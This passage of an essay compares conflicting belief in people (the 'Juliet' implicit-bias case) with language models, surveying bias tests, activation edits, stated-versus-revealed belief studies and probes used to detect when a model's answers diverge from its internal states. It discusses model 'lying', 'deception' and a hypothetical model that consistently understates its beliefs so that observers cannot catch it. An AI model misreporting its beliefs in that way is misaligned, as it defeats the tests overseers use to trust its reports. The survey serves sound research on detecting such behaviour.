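Schwitzgebel thinks this adds only confusion, and that it would be clearer to say in which respects Juliet acts like an egalitarian and in which she doesn't. He compares the claim to calling a computer both reliable and unreliable because it tends to crash after a print job. If someone says instead that one part of Juliet believes in equality and another part doesn't, he asks how the parts communicate and how many attitudes they share.

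Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) answer in *Against dispositionalism* that beliefs are representations literally stored in the mind, in separate fragments that needn't agree. They take an example from David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a certain railroad ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. He could believe all three because he hadn't brought them together. On their account, Juliet stores egalitarian beliefs in one fragment, which she draws on when she speaks and plans, and racist beliefs in another, which affects low-level behavior such as crossing the street to avoid someone. Saying that she believes both is then a claim about how her mind is organized, and it could turn out to be false.

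This explains how a contradiction can last, but the division of labor doesn't fit Juliet very well. Grading an essay and comparing job applicants aren't low-level behavior, and she does both while paying attention. Frankish's campaigning Juliet also fits poorly, because her egalitarian belief affects her conduct as well as her speech. Frankish distinguishes reflective beliefs, which guide people when they consciously recall them, from non-reflective ones, which operate by default. That would account for Juliet's grading, provided she isn't thinking about equality as she grades. Marley-Payne objects that two kinds of belief are too few, since people's snap judgments, mental images and considered opinions can all conflict with one another.

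Schwitzgebel raises a different difficulty for stored beliefs. Having a representation isn't enough for belief, because the early stages of vision contain representations that nobody believes. On the main representational theories, a belief must also be connected with much of the rest of the mind. If each of Juliet's two representations has only some of the right connections, he would say that she doesn't fully believe either.

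### She is in between

Schwitzgebel concludes that Juliet is in a state of in-between belief, so it isn't quite right either to say that she believes in equality or to deny it. He starts from Gilbert Ryle's example of someone who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin, and who tells others so, skates warily, shudders, and imagines people falling in. Sometimes a missing reaction can be excused. A skater who keeps quiet because he would enjoy seeing the others fall in, for example, still believes that the ice is thin. But not every missing reaction can be excused, and a person who lacks some of the reactions without an excuse has only part of the pattern that goes with the belief.

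We already talk this way about character. If Villia is scrupulously honest except about her dating life, a plain "yes" or "no" to whether she is honest would mislead. Schwitzgebel allows short answers where the listener's purpose is clear. For example, we can tell someone who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate that she believes in equality, and tell the student choosing classes that she doesn't.

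By the usual definition, then, Juliet is neither clearly sincere nor clearly insincere, which is hard to reconcile with the description of her as completely sincere. Schwitzgebel recognizes this problem and suggests, without choosing between the two, that sincerity might require only a judgment, or only some of the dispositions that make up a belief.

Schwitzgebel also thinks Ben knows the bridge is closed, although Ben is somewhere between believing it and not believing it. It seems natural for Ben's wife to tell him, "You know the bridge is closed." On this view, knowledge is a capacity, and belief is a tendency to use it. Most philosophers think that nobody can know something without believing it.

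Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, objects to the in-between verdict with the example of Fiona, who has a phobia of heights. Fiona is terrified on the glass walkway, but she judges that it is safe, would bet on it, and draws the right conclusions from its being safe. A calm visitor says and bets the same. Albahari thinks that if belief explains the calm visitor's bets, it must explain Fiona's too. Schwitzgebel could reply that the calm visitor's belief also explains why he strolls across, and that if we say without qualification that Fiona believes the walkway is safe, we will expect her to stroll across too.

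Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that a list of dispositions describes behavior without explaining it. In a 1956 study by Jerome Bruner and colleagues, people sorted playing cards more slowly and made more mistakes when told to pile up the "non-diamonds and non-hearts" than when told to pile up the spades and clubs, though these are the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum infer that people represent the task in a sentence-like form, and that the extra "non-" takes time to process. Schwitzgebel could include slow sorting among the dispositions that go with the "non-" belief, but he would still have to explain why the sorting is slow. Even so, the experiment doesn't settle what Juliet believes, because she might have stored two sentences without connecting either to the rest of her mind in the way that belief requires.

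### One verdict for each case

Albahari thinks no single verdict fits everyone. She holds that a person can qualify as a believer either by what she judges or by how she acts, and she offers a test for deciding which verdict fits a given case. We first state the two conflicting propositions and check which one the person endorses in a way that shows up in her inferences and bets. We then set her reflective behavior aside and ask how she would act and feel, given what she wants, if she believed the other proposition. If that matches what she actually does, she believes the other one too. If her reactions only add a tremble or a hesitation to conduct that her stated belief guides, they come from an alief.

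By this test, the ordinary visitor to the walkway has a belief and a conflicting alief, but Fiona has contradictory beliefs, since she behaves just as she would if the platform were about to collapse. Albahari thinks Juliet has contradictory beliefs too. In Albahari's view, people more commonly act overtly on their egalitarian views and show bias only in psychological tests, and she ascribes racist aliefs to those people.

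The test explains the difference between trembling and fleeing well, but Albahari overstates her case when she says that Juliet acts "exactly" like someone who believes in racial differences. Schwitzgebel's Juliet is also shocked when she hears a blatantly racist remark, a gut reaction that a convinced racist wouldn't have. How closely Juliet must match a believer is the same question of degree that led Schwitzgebel to his in-between verdict.

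### Associations, beliefs and patchy endorsements

Implicit bias is a tendency to judge or treat members of a group in ways that conflict with one's stated views. Whether Juliet's bias could be a belief depends partly on what kind of mental state produces it. Berger's *Implicit Attitudes and Awareness* describes a common model in psychology, in which the state is only an association between ideas, such as black men and danger, and not the proposition that black men are dangerous.

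Mandelbaum argues in a 2016 paper that implicit biases are propositional beliefs. As Berger reports, he cites evidence that merely supposing something can create or alter an implicit attitude, which would be hard to explain if the attitude had no propositional structure. Levy, in *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, accepts that biases can't be mere associations. In some experiments, people who learned that a group they were biased against disliked a second, unfamiliar group came to favor the second group. Mere association with bad feelings and a disliked group should have made them like the second group less. They seem to have reasoned, without noticing, that their enemy's enemy was their friend. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues had proposed an associative explanation of such patterns in 2002, but Levy doubts that it covers this result.

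Levy nevertheless denies that biases are beliefs, because he thinks they fail what we can call the inference test. A state passes this test if it combines with a person's other beliefs to yield new conclusions. Someone who believes that tigers have stripes, and learns that an animal is a tiger, can infer that it has stripes. The philosopher Stephen Stich gave an example of a state that fails. A linguist might unconsciously use a rule of grammar whenever she speaks, and also believe that if English has that rule, Noam Chomsky is mistaken. She still couldn't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the rule isn't available to her reasoning.

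Levy calls implicit biases "patchy endorsements" because they take part in some inferences but not in enough of them to count as beliefs. He relies heavily on their insensitivity to the word "not", and cites Rozin's "not poison" label, though the picture on that label may explain the result. A study by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues (2008) provides more direct evidence. *Beliefs and biases* (Spaulding 2021) reports that people in the study formed equivalent implicit attitudes whether they received a piece of information or its negation.

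Ordinary beliefs don't always pass the test. Marley-Payne notes that people asked whether any four-letter English word ends in E-N-Y may not think of one, although they know how to spell "deny". Biases also sometimes do better on the test than one might expect. When the name on a résumé influences an employer, Marley-Payne thinks the bias must draw on beliefs about which names are common in which racial group, although a chain of associations from name to group to stereotype might have the same effect.

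Inference can also happen without awareness. In an experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012), people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then saw a "3" too briefly to notice it. They then responded faster to an "8", but a hidden "8" didn't make them respond faster to a "3". So a state doesn't fail the inference test just because it is unconscious. The test depends on how many inferences the state takes part in, and nobody has said how many are enough. An evaluator could apply the test to a language model's probed state by checking whether that state also affects the model's answers to questions that depend on the original statement, but she too would have to decide how many inferences are enough.

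Spaulding thinks philosophers should stop asking whether biases are beliefs until they know more precisely what biases represent. Juliet's bias might represent that black people are less intelligent, or only that certain students don't look bright. If she ignored research on average intelligence, she would be ignoring direct evidence about the first. That research has much less to do with the second, which might change only if she got to know the students.

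### What the Implicit Association Test can show

Psychologists measure such biases with tasks like the Implicit Association Test. In one version, people sort faces and words as quickly and accurately as they can. In one round they group old faces with pleasant words, such as "beautiful", and young faces with unpleasant ones, such as "hate". In another round they do the reverse. If someone is faster and more accurate when old faces go with unpleasant words, researchers infer that she has an implicit bias against old people.

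Hahn and colleagues (2014) found that people were good at predicting their own results, although the test's name suggests that it reveals something they can't find out for themselves. A bigger problem is that the results vary. Spaulding reports that the same person may show a moderate association on one occasion and a slight or strong one on the next. Results from different tests meant to measure the same bias also correlate only weakly. Edouard Machery argues that they would correlate much better if the tests were all detecting one attitude, and he concludes that biases are character traits, not mental states. Keith Payne and colleagues proposed instead in 2017 that the tests mostly show which ideas a situation brings to mind in a whole population. A group's average could then be informative even if an individual's score wasn't.

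Berger reads meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, as suggesting that implicit measures such as this test also predict behavior only to a small extent. Lai and colleagues (2016) found that many ways of reducing scores, such as vividly imagining someone who defies the stereotype, worked for only a few hours or days. Even if Juliet's score fell permanently, someone would have to look at the grades she gives to find out whether she had begun to grade fairly.

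None of this affects the question of what Juliet believes, because Schwitzgebel describes her by her surprise, her grading and her decisions about applicants. He says that a biased score alone might not justify calling someone racist in the way Juliet seems to be. The weak measures matter more to the dispute over what implicit bias is, since both sides rely on experiments with such tests. They also weaken Schwitzgebel's argument that biased reactions respond to evidence. He cites a 2009 study in which scores on the Implicit Association Test fell sharply among people who had seen a lot of Barack Obama's presidential campaign, but a fall in scores may not reflect a change in anything as lasting as Juliet's bias.

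It is also unclear how many people are like Juliet. Many white Americans get a biased score, but this does not show that Juliets are common, because scores do not reliably match conduct. Many of these people may treat others fairly, and some people with unbiased scores may not. Studies of conduct are better evidence. In one common design, researchers ask people to rate résumés that are identical except for the name, which is close to what Juliet does when she sits on a hiring committee.

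## Models that disavow a stereotype or state a probability and then choose otherwise

Researchers can give a language model much the same test as the fictional Juliet. They check what it says about a stereotype, then give it a choice that the stereotype might influence. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models this way. Such tests use only the text a model produces, so they work on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't see.

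If a model's choices don't match its statements, the model might resemble Juliet, with one lasting state behind what it says and another behind what it chooses. Its choices should then lean the same way in many different tasks. The mismatch might instead be noise, in which case a slightly different prompt would often remove or reverse it. Or the model might have a single coherent belief that it reports badly, in which case an observer who corrected for the distortion could predict its choices from its statements.

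### Word lists and workshop leaders

GPT-4 did well on the standard bias tests. One test includes questions that ask which of two people fits a stereotype but don't give enough information to tell, and GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time. It wrote about different social groups in much the same tone and treated them almost alike in 70 yes-or-no decisions. Earlier research had found that it overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". Bai and colleagues ran the standard tests only on GPT-4, so their paper gives less evidence that the other seven models disavow stereotypes.

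Their word-association test adapts the Implicit Association Test. The prompt lists words in random order and tells the model to write one of two names or group labels after each. For example, it might have to write "Julia" or "Ben" after "wedding" and "office". If a and b are the two labels, and Xa and Xb are the words that the stereotype links to each, the score is

bias = N(a, Xa) / [N(a, Xa) + N(a, Xb)] + N(b, Xb) / [N(b, Xa) + N(b, Xb)] − 1,

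where N(a, Xa) is the number of words from Xa that the model pairs with a. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. When GPT-4 divided fourteen school subjects between "girl" and "boy", five of the seven it gave to "girl" were arts or humanities and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were sciences. That makes 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. When it divided eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words between "white" and "black", every pleasant word went to "white" and every unpleasant one to "black", for a score of 1.

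Bai and colleagues tested eight models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca-7B and three sizes of Llama 2) on 21 stereotypes, nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health. They found significant bias on 19 of the 21, all except Asian and Hispanic names. Larger models tended to show more bias. Across 33,600 prompts, the average score differed from zero with a t statistic of 76.39, but t grows with the number of prompts. Dividing it by the square root of that number gives an average bias of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is moderate.

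In the second test, the models make decisions. GPT-4 writes short profiles of a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. It tended to give Julia the weddings. Given a Black and a white job candidate, it was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the white candidate for an executive's. The models declined to answer about a fifth of the decision prompts, but never refused a word list. For the 26,529 decisions they made, t was 36.25, which implies that roughly 61 per cent went against the marginalized group, compared with an average of 50 per cent for an unbiased model.

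Bai and colleagues also had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt, to see whether the word lists predicted the decisions. In a logistic regression, each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7 (coefficient 0.986). The researchers acknowledge that the decisions closely mirrored the word lists. The link may be partly an artefact of the shared prompt, since a model that has just paired Julia with "wedding" may continue in the same way.

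The results look much like Juliet's case, since the models lean the same way across many prompts while GPT-4 rejects the stereotypes when asked about them directly. But the word-association prompt doesn't require a judgment about what is true, and it has no option for "neither". A person who thought the stereotype false could write the same list by guessing what the tester had in mind. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the scores with human ones, because the human test measures reaction times, while the model states its pairings openly.

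The decisions are better evidence, although they also force a choice. The model has to pick someone to lead the wedding workshop, and without other information, even a weak association could determine whom it picks. When the researchers asked about one person at a time, GPT-4 was much less biased and usually agreed that a female student should study science. Juliet's bias is stronger, because it lowers the grade she gives even a single essay.

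### What happens when the model reasons first

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-association test with newer models and fifteen of the stereotypes. They compared answers that a model gave at once with answers it gave after reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps. The average scores were:

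| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Claude Opus 4.1 shows the effect of reasoning more clearly, because the researchers could switch reasoning on and off in the same model.

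Reasoning didn't weaken every association. Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "cause" and "restore", which people rate as neutral but which usually appear alongside negative words ("cause damage") or positive ones ("restore peace"). The models tended to pair the first kind with unpleasant words and the second with pleasant ones, whether or not they reasoned. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning leads the models to apply values that developers trained into them, and those values don't cover words like "cause".

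If so, the drop resembles Juliet noticing her bias and reading a student's comments more generously. But a model may also have learned what a good answer to such questions looks like. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that the reasoning models might only score better on this task while still showing their biases in other ways.

Another replication, *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, in English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

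### Hiring decisions and an edit to the activations

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models on decisions closer to those Juliet makes on a hiring committee. They gave the models résumés that differed only in details signalling race or gender, such as the name, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a bare version of the task, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added ordinary details, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B, an openly available model, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points.

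Whenever any of the models showed a bias, it favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The bias persisted after Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases about diversity from the description of Meta's culture. GPT-4 had shown the opposite bias when Bai and colleagues asked it to match candidates to jobs. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a settled belief that Black people are less able should have hurt Black candidates in both studies.

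The size of the gap also changed easily. With Meta's details, three commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These vanished when the models had to reason before answering and returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10 per cent of candidates. The direction never reversed, although pure noise would sometimes have reversed it. So the models seem to have a consistent tendency that depends heavily on the setting, which is closer to Rowbottom's view of Juliet than to the view that she holds a fixed racist belief.

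The models' stated reasons didn't reveal any of this. Karvonen and Marks identified 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. That doesn't show that the model was hiding something, since people often fail to notice what influenced them and offer other reasons in good faith.

For four openly available models, the researchers could also intervene on the activations. They averaged the activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people, and the difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gave them a direction u for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While a model read a résumé, they changed each activation vector v to

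v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The product v·u measures how far v lies along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every candidate to that midpoint and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was a college affiliation, such as Morehouse, a historically Black college.

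Like the edits to Othello-GPT's board, this edit shows that the model uses the information, here a candidate's race or gender, in its decisions. It doesn't show what attitude toward Black people or women, if any, lies behind those decisions. Hiding candidates' race would stop a racist employer from discriminating, but it would also stop an employer from overcorrecting for past unfairness.

### A stated 60 per cent and a refused bet

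Stereotypes are a difficult case because developers train models not to endorse them. Researchers have also looked for gaps between words and choices on neutral subjects, where a model has less reason to say one thing and do another. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows the economists' distinction between the preferences people state and those their choices reveal. Other studies make a similar comparison for beliefs. Gendler counted willingness to bet among the signs of belief, and Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested whether models bet in the direction their stated beliefs favor. They found that the bets were inconsistent with the stated beliefs. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, compared models' stated answers with "revealed beliefs", which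 they inferred from the probabilities a model assigns to different completions of a text.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask how much such inconsistencies prove. Suppose a model gives an event a 60 per cent probability, then refuses a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. By the model's own estimate, the bet would gain it an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. A bet that wins r points for each point risked breaks even at a probability of 1/(r + 1), so this one is worth taking at any probability above one third. The refusal therefore seems to prove that the model doesn't believe the probability it stated.

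It might only show that the model is reluctant to bet. Smolin and Wilder assume that for each case the model has one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its degree of belief. The chance that it takes a given action (a = 1) then follows the formula

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β·logit(z),

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). Each kind of decision has its own α and β. A large β makes the model switch sharply from refusing to accepting as z rises, and the switch comes where logit(z) = −α/β.

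To see how this handles the refused bet, take invented values of α = −1.7 and β = 2. The model then becomes more likely to accept than refuse only when z passes about 0.7. At z = 0.6, logit(z) is 0.41, the right-hand side is about −0.89, and the model accepts only 29 per cent of the time. At z = 0.9 it accepts 94 per cent of the time. A model like this has a coherent belief and sincerely reports 60 per cent, but it is much too cautious about bets at these odds. (A person who behaved this way might just dislike risk, and Smolin and Wilder don't say whether the behavior is irrational.)

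A single refusal fits other explanations equally well. The model may have refused by chance, or its real degree of belief may be 20 per cent. Telling these explanations apart requires many cases and many kinds of question.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder collected 500 cases in each of three subjects. In the first, the model decides whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly the werewolf, and decides whether to vote someone out. In the third, social science, it predicts which of two experimental conditions will produce the higher result.

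The model received sixteen separate questions for each case. Three were about probability, including a request for a plain number, and the other thirteen called for a decision. Twelve of those decisions came in matched sets of three. For example, the model might have to decide whether to act if the probability had to exceed one third, whether to act if missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and whether to take a bet at two to one. Someone who maximizes the average payoff would treat these as the same problem.

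The researchers estimated z for new cases from the three probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases ranked in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, and predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. For these models, the plain stated probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

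Weaker models were much less predictable. Their choices moved in the right direction as z rose, but weakly and noisily, and they often needed a higher probability to act when the problem was framed as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models whose decision thresholds Smolin and Wilder plot, showed almost none of this. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models can have degrees of belief that they translate badly into numbers and actions. That seems reasonable where the distortion is regular, but there is less reason to attribute any belief to a model whose choices are mostly noise.

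Juliet would not fit this model well, because predicting what she says would require a different number from predicting how she grades. Smolin and Wilder tried giving each case two hidden numbers, and their predictions didn't detectably improve. This is good evidence against a Juliet-like split, but only on these subjects. Developers have no particular reason to train a language model to disavow an opinion about kidney disease, so the result doesn't carry over to stereotypes.

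Even a capable model may not hold the same belief in every conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers on a given case came from differences between its pieces of reasoning. So if researchers ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, a mismatch may mean that the model formed different beliefs in the two conversations.

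### Knowing more than they say

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), including Wilder, had earlier reported a less favorable result in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave models medical cases, asked for the probability of a disease, and separately asked them to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about the patient, an observer who knows that probability should learn nothing more from the decision about whether the patient is ill. If the decision does help predict illness, the model in some sense has information that its stated probability leaves out.

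All sixteen combinations of model and medical task failed this test, mostly by small margins. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by about 15 per cent on average for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Some of those smaller improvements may have been due to chance.

This doesn't have to mean that the models were holding anything back. If a model has a steady degree of belief but the number it states fluctuates around that belief, its decision will provide extra information about the belief, just as a second reading from an imprecise thermometer provides extra information about the temperature. Smolin and Wilder's hidden number allows for this fluctuation, so the two studies are compatible.

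Stated probabilities can also be inconsistent with one another. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave stock-market forecasts so inconsistent that someone betting against them could make a guaranteed profit. The profit averaged about 0.2 per cent of the stake and reached 1 per cent on only 6 of 100 stock-days. The inconsistencies were therefore usually small, and people's probabilities aren't perfectly consistent either.

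### Why good prediction doesn't show candor

Smolin and Wilder hope their method will help researchers judge when it makes sense to accuse a model of deception. The method can show that a model behaves as if it had a belief, but not that the model states that belief honestly.

Suppose a model's activations would support a 60 per cent chance that a patient has kidney disease, but it always says 30 per cent, and it has been told to order a test if the chance exceeds 50 per cent. If it orders no test, to match the lie, everything it says and does will be consistent with a sincere belief of 30 per cent, and an observer will predict its behaviour very well. If it orders the test anyway, its actions will conflict with its words, but the observer may still not suspect a lie. Smolin and Wilder tie the scale of z to the probabilities that the model reports, so a model that consistently understated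 its belief would only appear to have an oddly low threshold for ordering tests.

Yamin and colleagues also concede that passing their tests "would not rule out deliberate misreporting or deception" by a sufficiently sophisticated system. Failing them doesn't prove dishonesty either, since an honest model that states numbers noisily also fails.

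## "Is Sting a police officer?": when a probe and a model's answer disagree

A model that always misreported its beliefs in the same way could pass any test that relies only on its words and choices. Researchers who can record the model's activations can also compare a probe's classification of a statement with the result of querying the model. Querying means asking the model about the statement and recording either its answer or the probability it gives each answer. A mismatch occurs when the probe and the query give different results. Early papers treated mismatches as evidence that models know more than they say, and one described them as lies.

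### Two early claims

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a probe that didn't need people to label statements as true or false, since people can't always tell. They relied on logic instead. The answer to "Are cats mammals?" can't be both yes and no, so they wrote out each question with both answers and recorded the model's activations for each version. They subtracted the average "yes" activations from every "yes" version, and did the same for "no", to stop the probe from merely detecting which word came last. The probe then gave a probability p⁺ that the "yes" version was true and a probability p⁻ that the "no" version was true. The researchers chose the probe's weights to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

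[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A useless probe that always gave 0.5 would score zero on this term. The second term measures confidence and is small only when at least one probability is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The formula doesn't determine which group of statements is true, so Burns and colleagues reported whichever labeling was more accurate.

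On ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy across five models. The models' own answers averaged 67.2 per cent, after a correction for their tendency to favor one answer over the other. A probe fitted with labels reached 83.7 per cent, so the method without labels missed a lot of the available information.

Burns and colleagues also tried to change the models' answers without changing what the models represented as true. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new question, hoping that the models would imitate them. This hardly affected most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the method's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This suggests that UnifiedQA still represented the right answer when it gave the wrong one. However, the researchers report in a footnote that correctly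 answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so UnifiedQA may have been confused by an unfamiliar kind of prompt rather than misled by the wrong answers. The method's accuracy did not fall on activations from the part of UnifiedQA that reads the question, but it fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent on those from the part that produces the answer. The researchers didn't test any model that was actively lying.

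Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, did use labels. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network on a language model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. The network's accuracy averaged 71 per cent for OPT-6.7b and 83 per cent for LLaMA2-7b. When they gave OPT-6.7b a few labeled examples and asked it directly, it was right only about 54 per cent of the time.

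In that test the models were given statements that other people had prepared, so they hadn't asserted anything. A model could lie only in sentences it produces itself. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b write 245 factual sentences, and the classifier was right on at most 64 per cent of them, or 71 per cent after Azaria and Mitchell adjusted its cut-off.

They also give three reasons why a model might write a falsehood that its activations later mark as false. First, a model writes one word at a time and can't go back. After "Pluto is the", the word "smallest" is a likely choice because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but it leaves few true ways to finish the sentence. GPT-4 finished it incorrectly with "dwarf planet in our solar system". Second, a sentence may have many true completions, each with a low probability, so that a single false one is the most likely. Third, models often choose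 words partly at random. None of these reasons involves an intention to mislead, so the word "lying" in the title goes beyond the paper's explanation. *Structured but Silent* (2026) still cites the paper as evidence that internal states can track the truth while a model confidently states a falsehood.

### Confabulation, heterogeneity and "deception"

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, asked what mismatches consist of. In their opening example, a model gives a high probability to "yes" when asked "Is Sting a police officer?", but a probe on its activations favors "no". (Sting was the singer of a band called the Police, which may explain the answer.)

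They compared queries with linear probes in two models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions that people typed into a search engine, SciQ of science exam questions with one right and one wrong answer, and CREAK of factual claims that are either true or false. These were the percentages of correct answers:

| Questions | GPT2-XL, query | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, query | GPT-J, probe |
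|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probes were always more accurate than the queries, but only by about a percentage point on BoolQ. To explain the difference, Liu and colleagues looked at how confident the probe and the query were on each question, and distinguished three kinds of mismatch. Invented numbers for the Sting question, where the right answer is "no", show how the three kinds differ.

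Suppose the query gives "no" a probability of 0.05 and the probe gives it 0.55. The model's output confidently identifies Sting as a police officer, while the probe's output is close to even. Liu and colleagues call this confabulation. The probe is scored as correct, but it has detected hardly any information that contradicts the model's answer.

If the query gives "no" a probability of 0.45 and the probe gives it 0.95, the probe is confident and the model is nearly undecided. Heterogeneity is a pattern across many questions, in which probes and queries do well on different ones. A single pair of numbers can't establish it, but this case would be an instance if the query is confidently right and the probe unsure on other questions.

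If the query gives "no" a probability of 0.05 and the probe gives it 0.95, the two contradict each other with high confidence. Liu and colleagues call this "deception", in quotation marks, because earlier papers had used the word. They don't claim that the models intend anything, and they say such a contradiction is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and say another.

Meeting Liu and colleagues' definition isn't strictly necessary for lying either. It requires the probe to be right and the model's answer to be wrong, but a liar can say something true by accident, as Sartre's prisoner did when he sent the guards to the cemetery. If a model had a false belief and contradicted it, the probe might be confidently wrong and the answer right. Liu and colleagues would count that as an error by the probe. They have no obvious alternative, because they judge a probe by whether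 its output matches the facts.

On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions were rare, and most mismatches involved a probe or a query with low confidence. The query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK produced a substantial number of "deception" cases, along with many probe errors. But the queries on CREAK were no more accurate than chance, so these cases are weak evidence that a model hides what it knows. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt for each experiment and suspect that a better one would have changed the results.

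They attribute much of the probes' advantage to calibration. When a well-calibrated source gives answers a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent of those answers are right. The probes were close to well calibrated on all three datasets, whereas GPT-J's own probabilities were reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two.

The comparison also favored the probes, because they had learned from many labeled examples while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correctly answered questions, its answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, although the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Part of what looks like hidden knowledge may therefore be the effect of training on labeled examples.

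A weighted average of the probe's and the query's probabilities did better than the probe alone in four of the six comparisons. The weights were chosen on separate questions. For GPT-J on SciQ, accuracy rose from 88.6 to 90.5 per cent. If the probe had been reading what the model represents as true, and the answers only distorted it, adding the answers shouldn't have helped.

### Gendler's method of elimination, applied to a model

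Gendler ruled out four ordinary explanations before concluding that her cases involved alief. Liu and colleagues' categories can also help rule out ordinary explanations, though their paper does not draw the comparison with Gendler.

Confabulation resembles the uncertainty in Gendler's umbrella example because in both cases the words are more confident than the state behind them. If most mismatches are confabulations, an evaluator can explain them without appealing to alief or lying.

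The cases that Liu and colleagues call "deception" look like Gendler's bluffing card player, but two probabilities can't show that a model aims to mislead anyone or that it is deceiving itself. Heterogeneity, which isn't on Gendler's list, is closer to the inconsistent beliefs that David Lewis held in separate fragments.

Only a confident contradiction in a model could resemble the conflict in Gendler's visitor to the glass walkway, and even then the roles may be reversed. The visitor's words express her belief. In the Sting example, the association between "Sting" and "police" seems more likely to have produced the model's answer, while the probe detected the more accurate internal state. A state isn't necessarily the alief because it is hidden.

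### The right answer among thirty

GPT2-XL and GPT-J were weak models even in 2023. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used newer models from the Mistral and Llama 3 families and let them answer in their own words. They found that a probe's success depends heavily on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the information about truth is strongest at "Hartford". They measured this with the AUC, which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For one Mistral model on trivia questions, the AUC was 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the answer.

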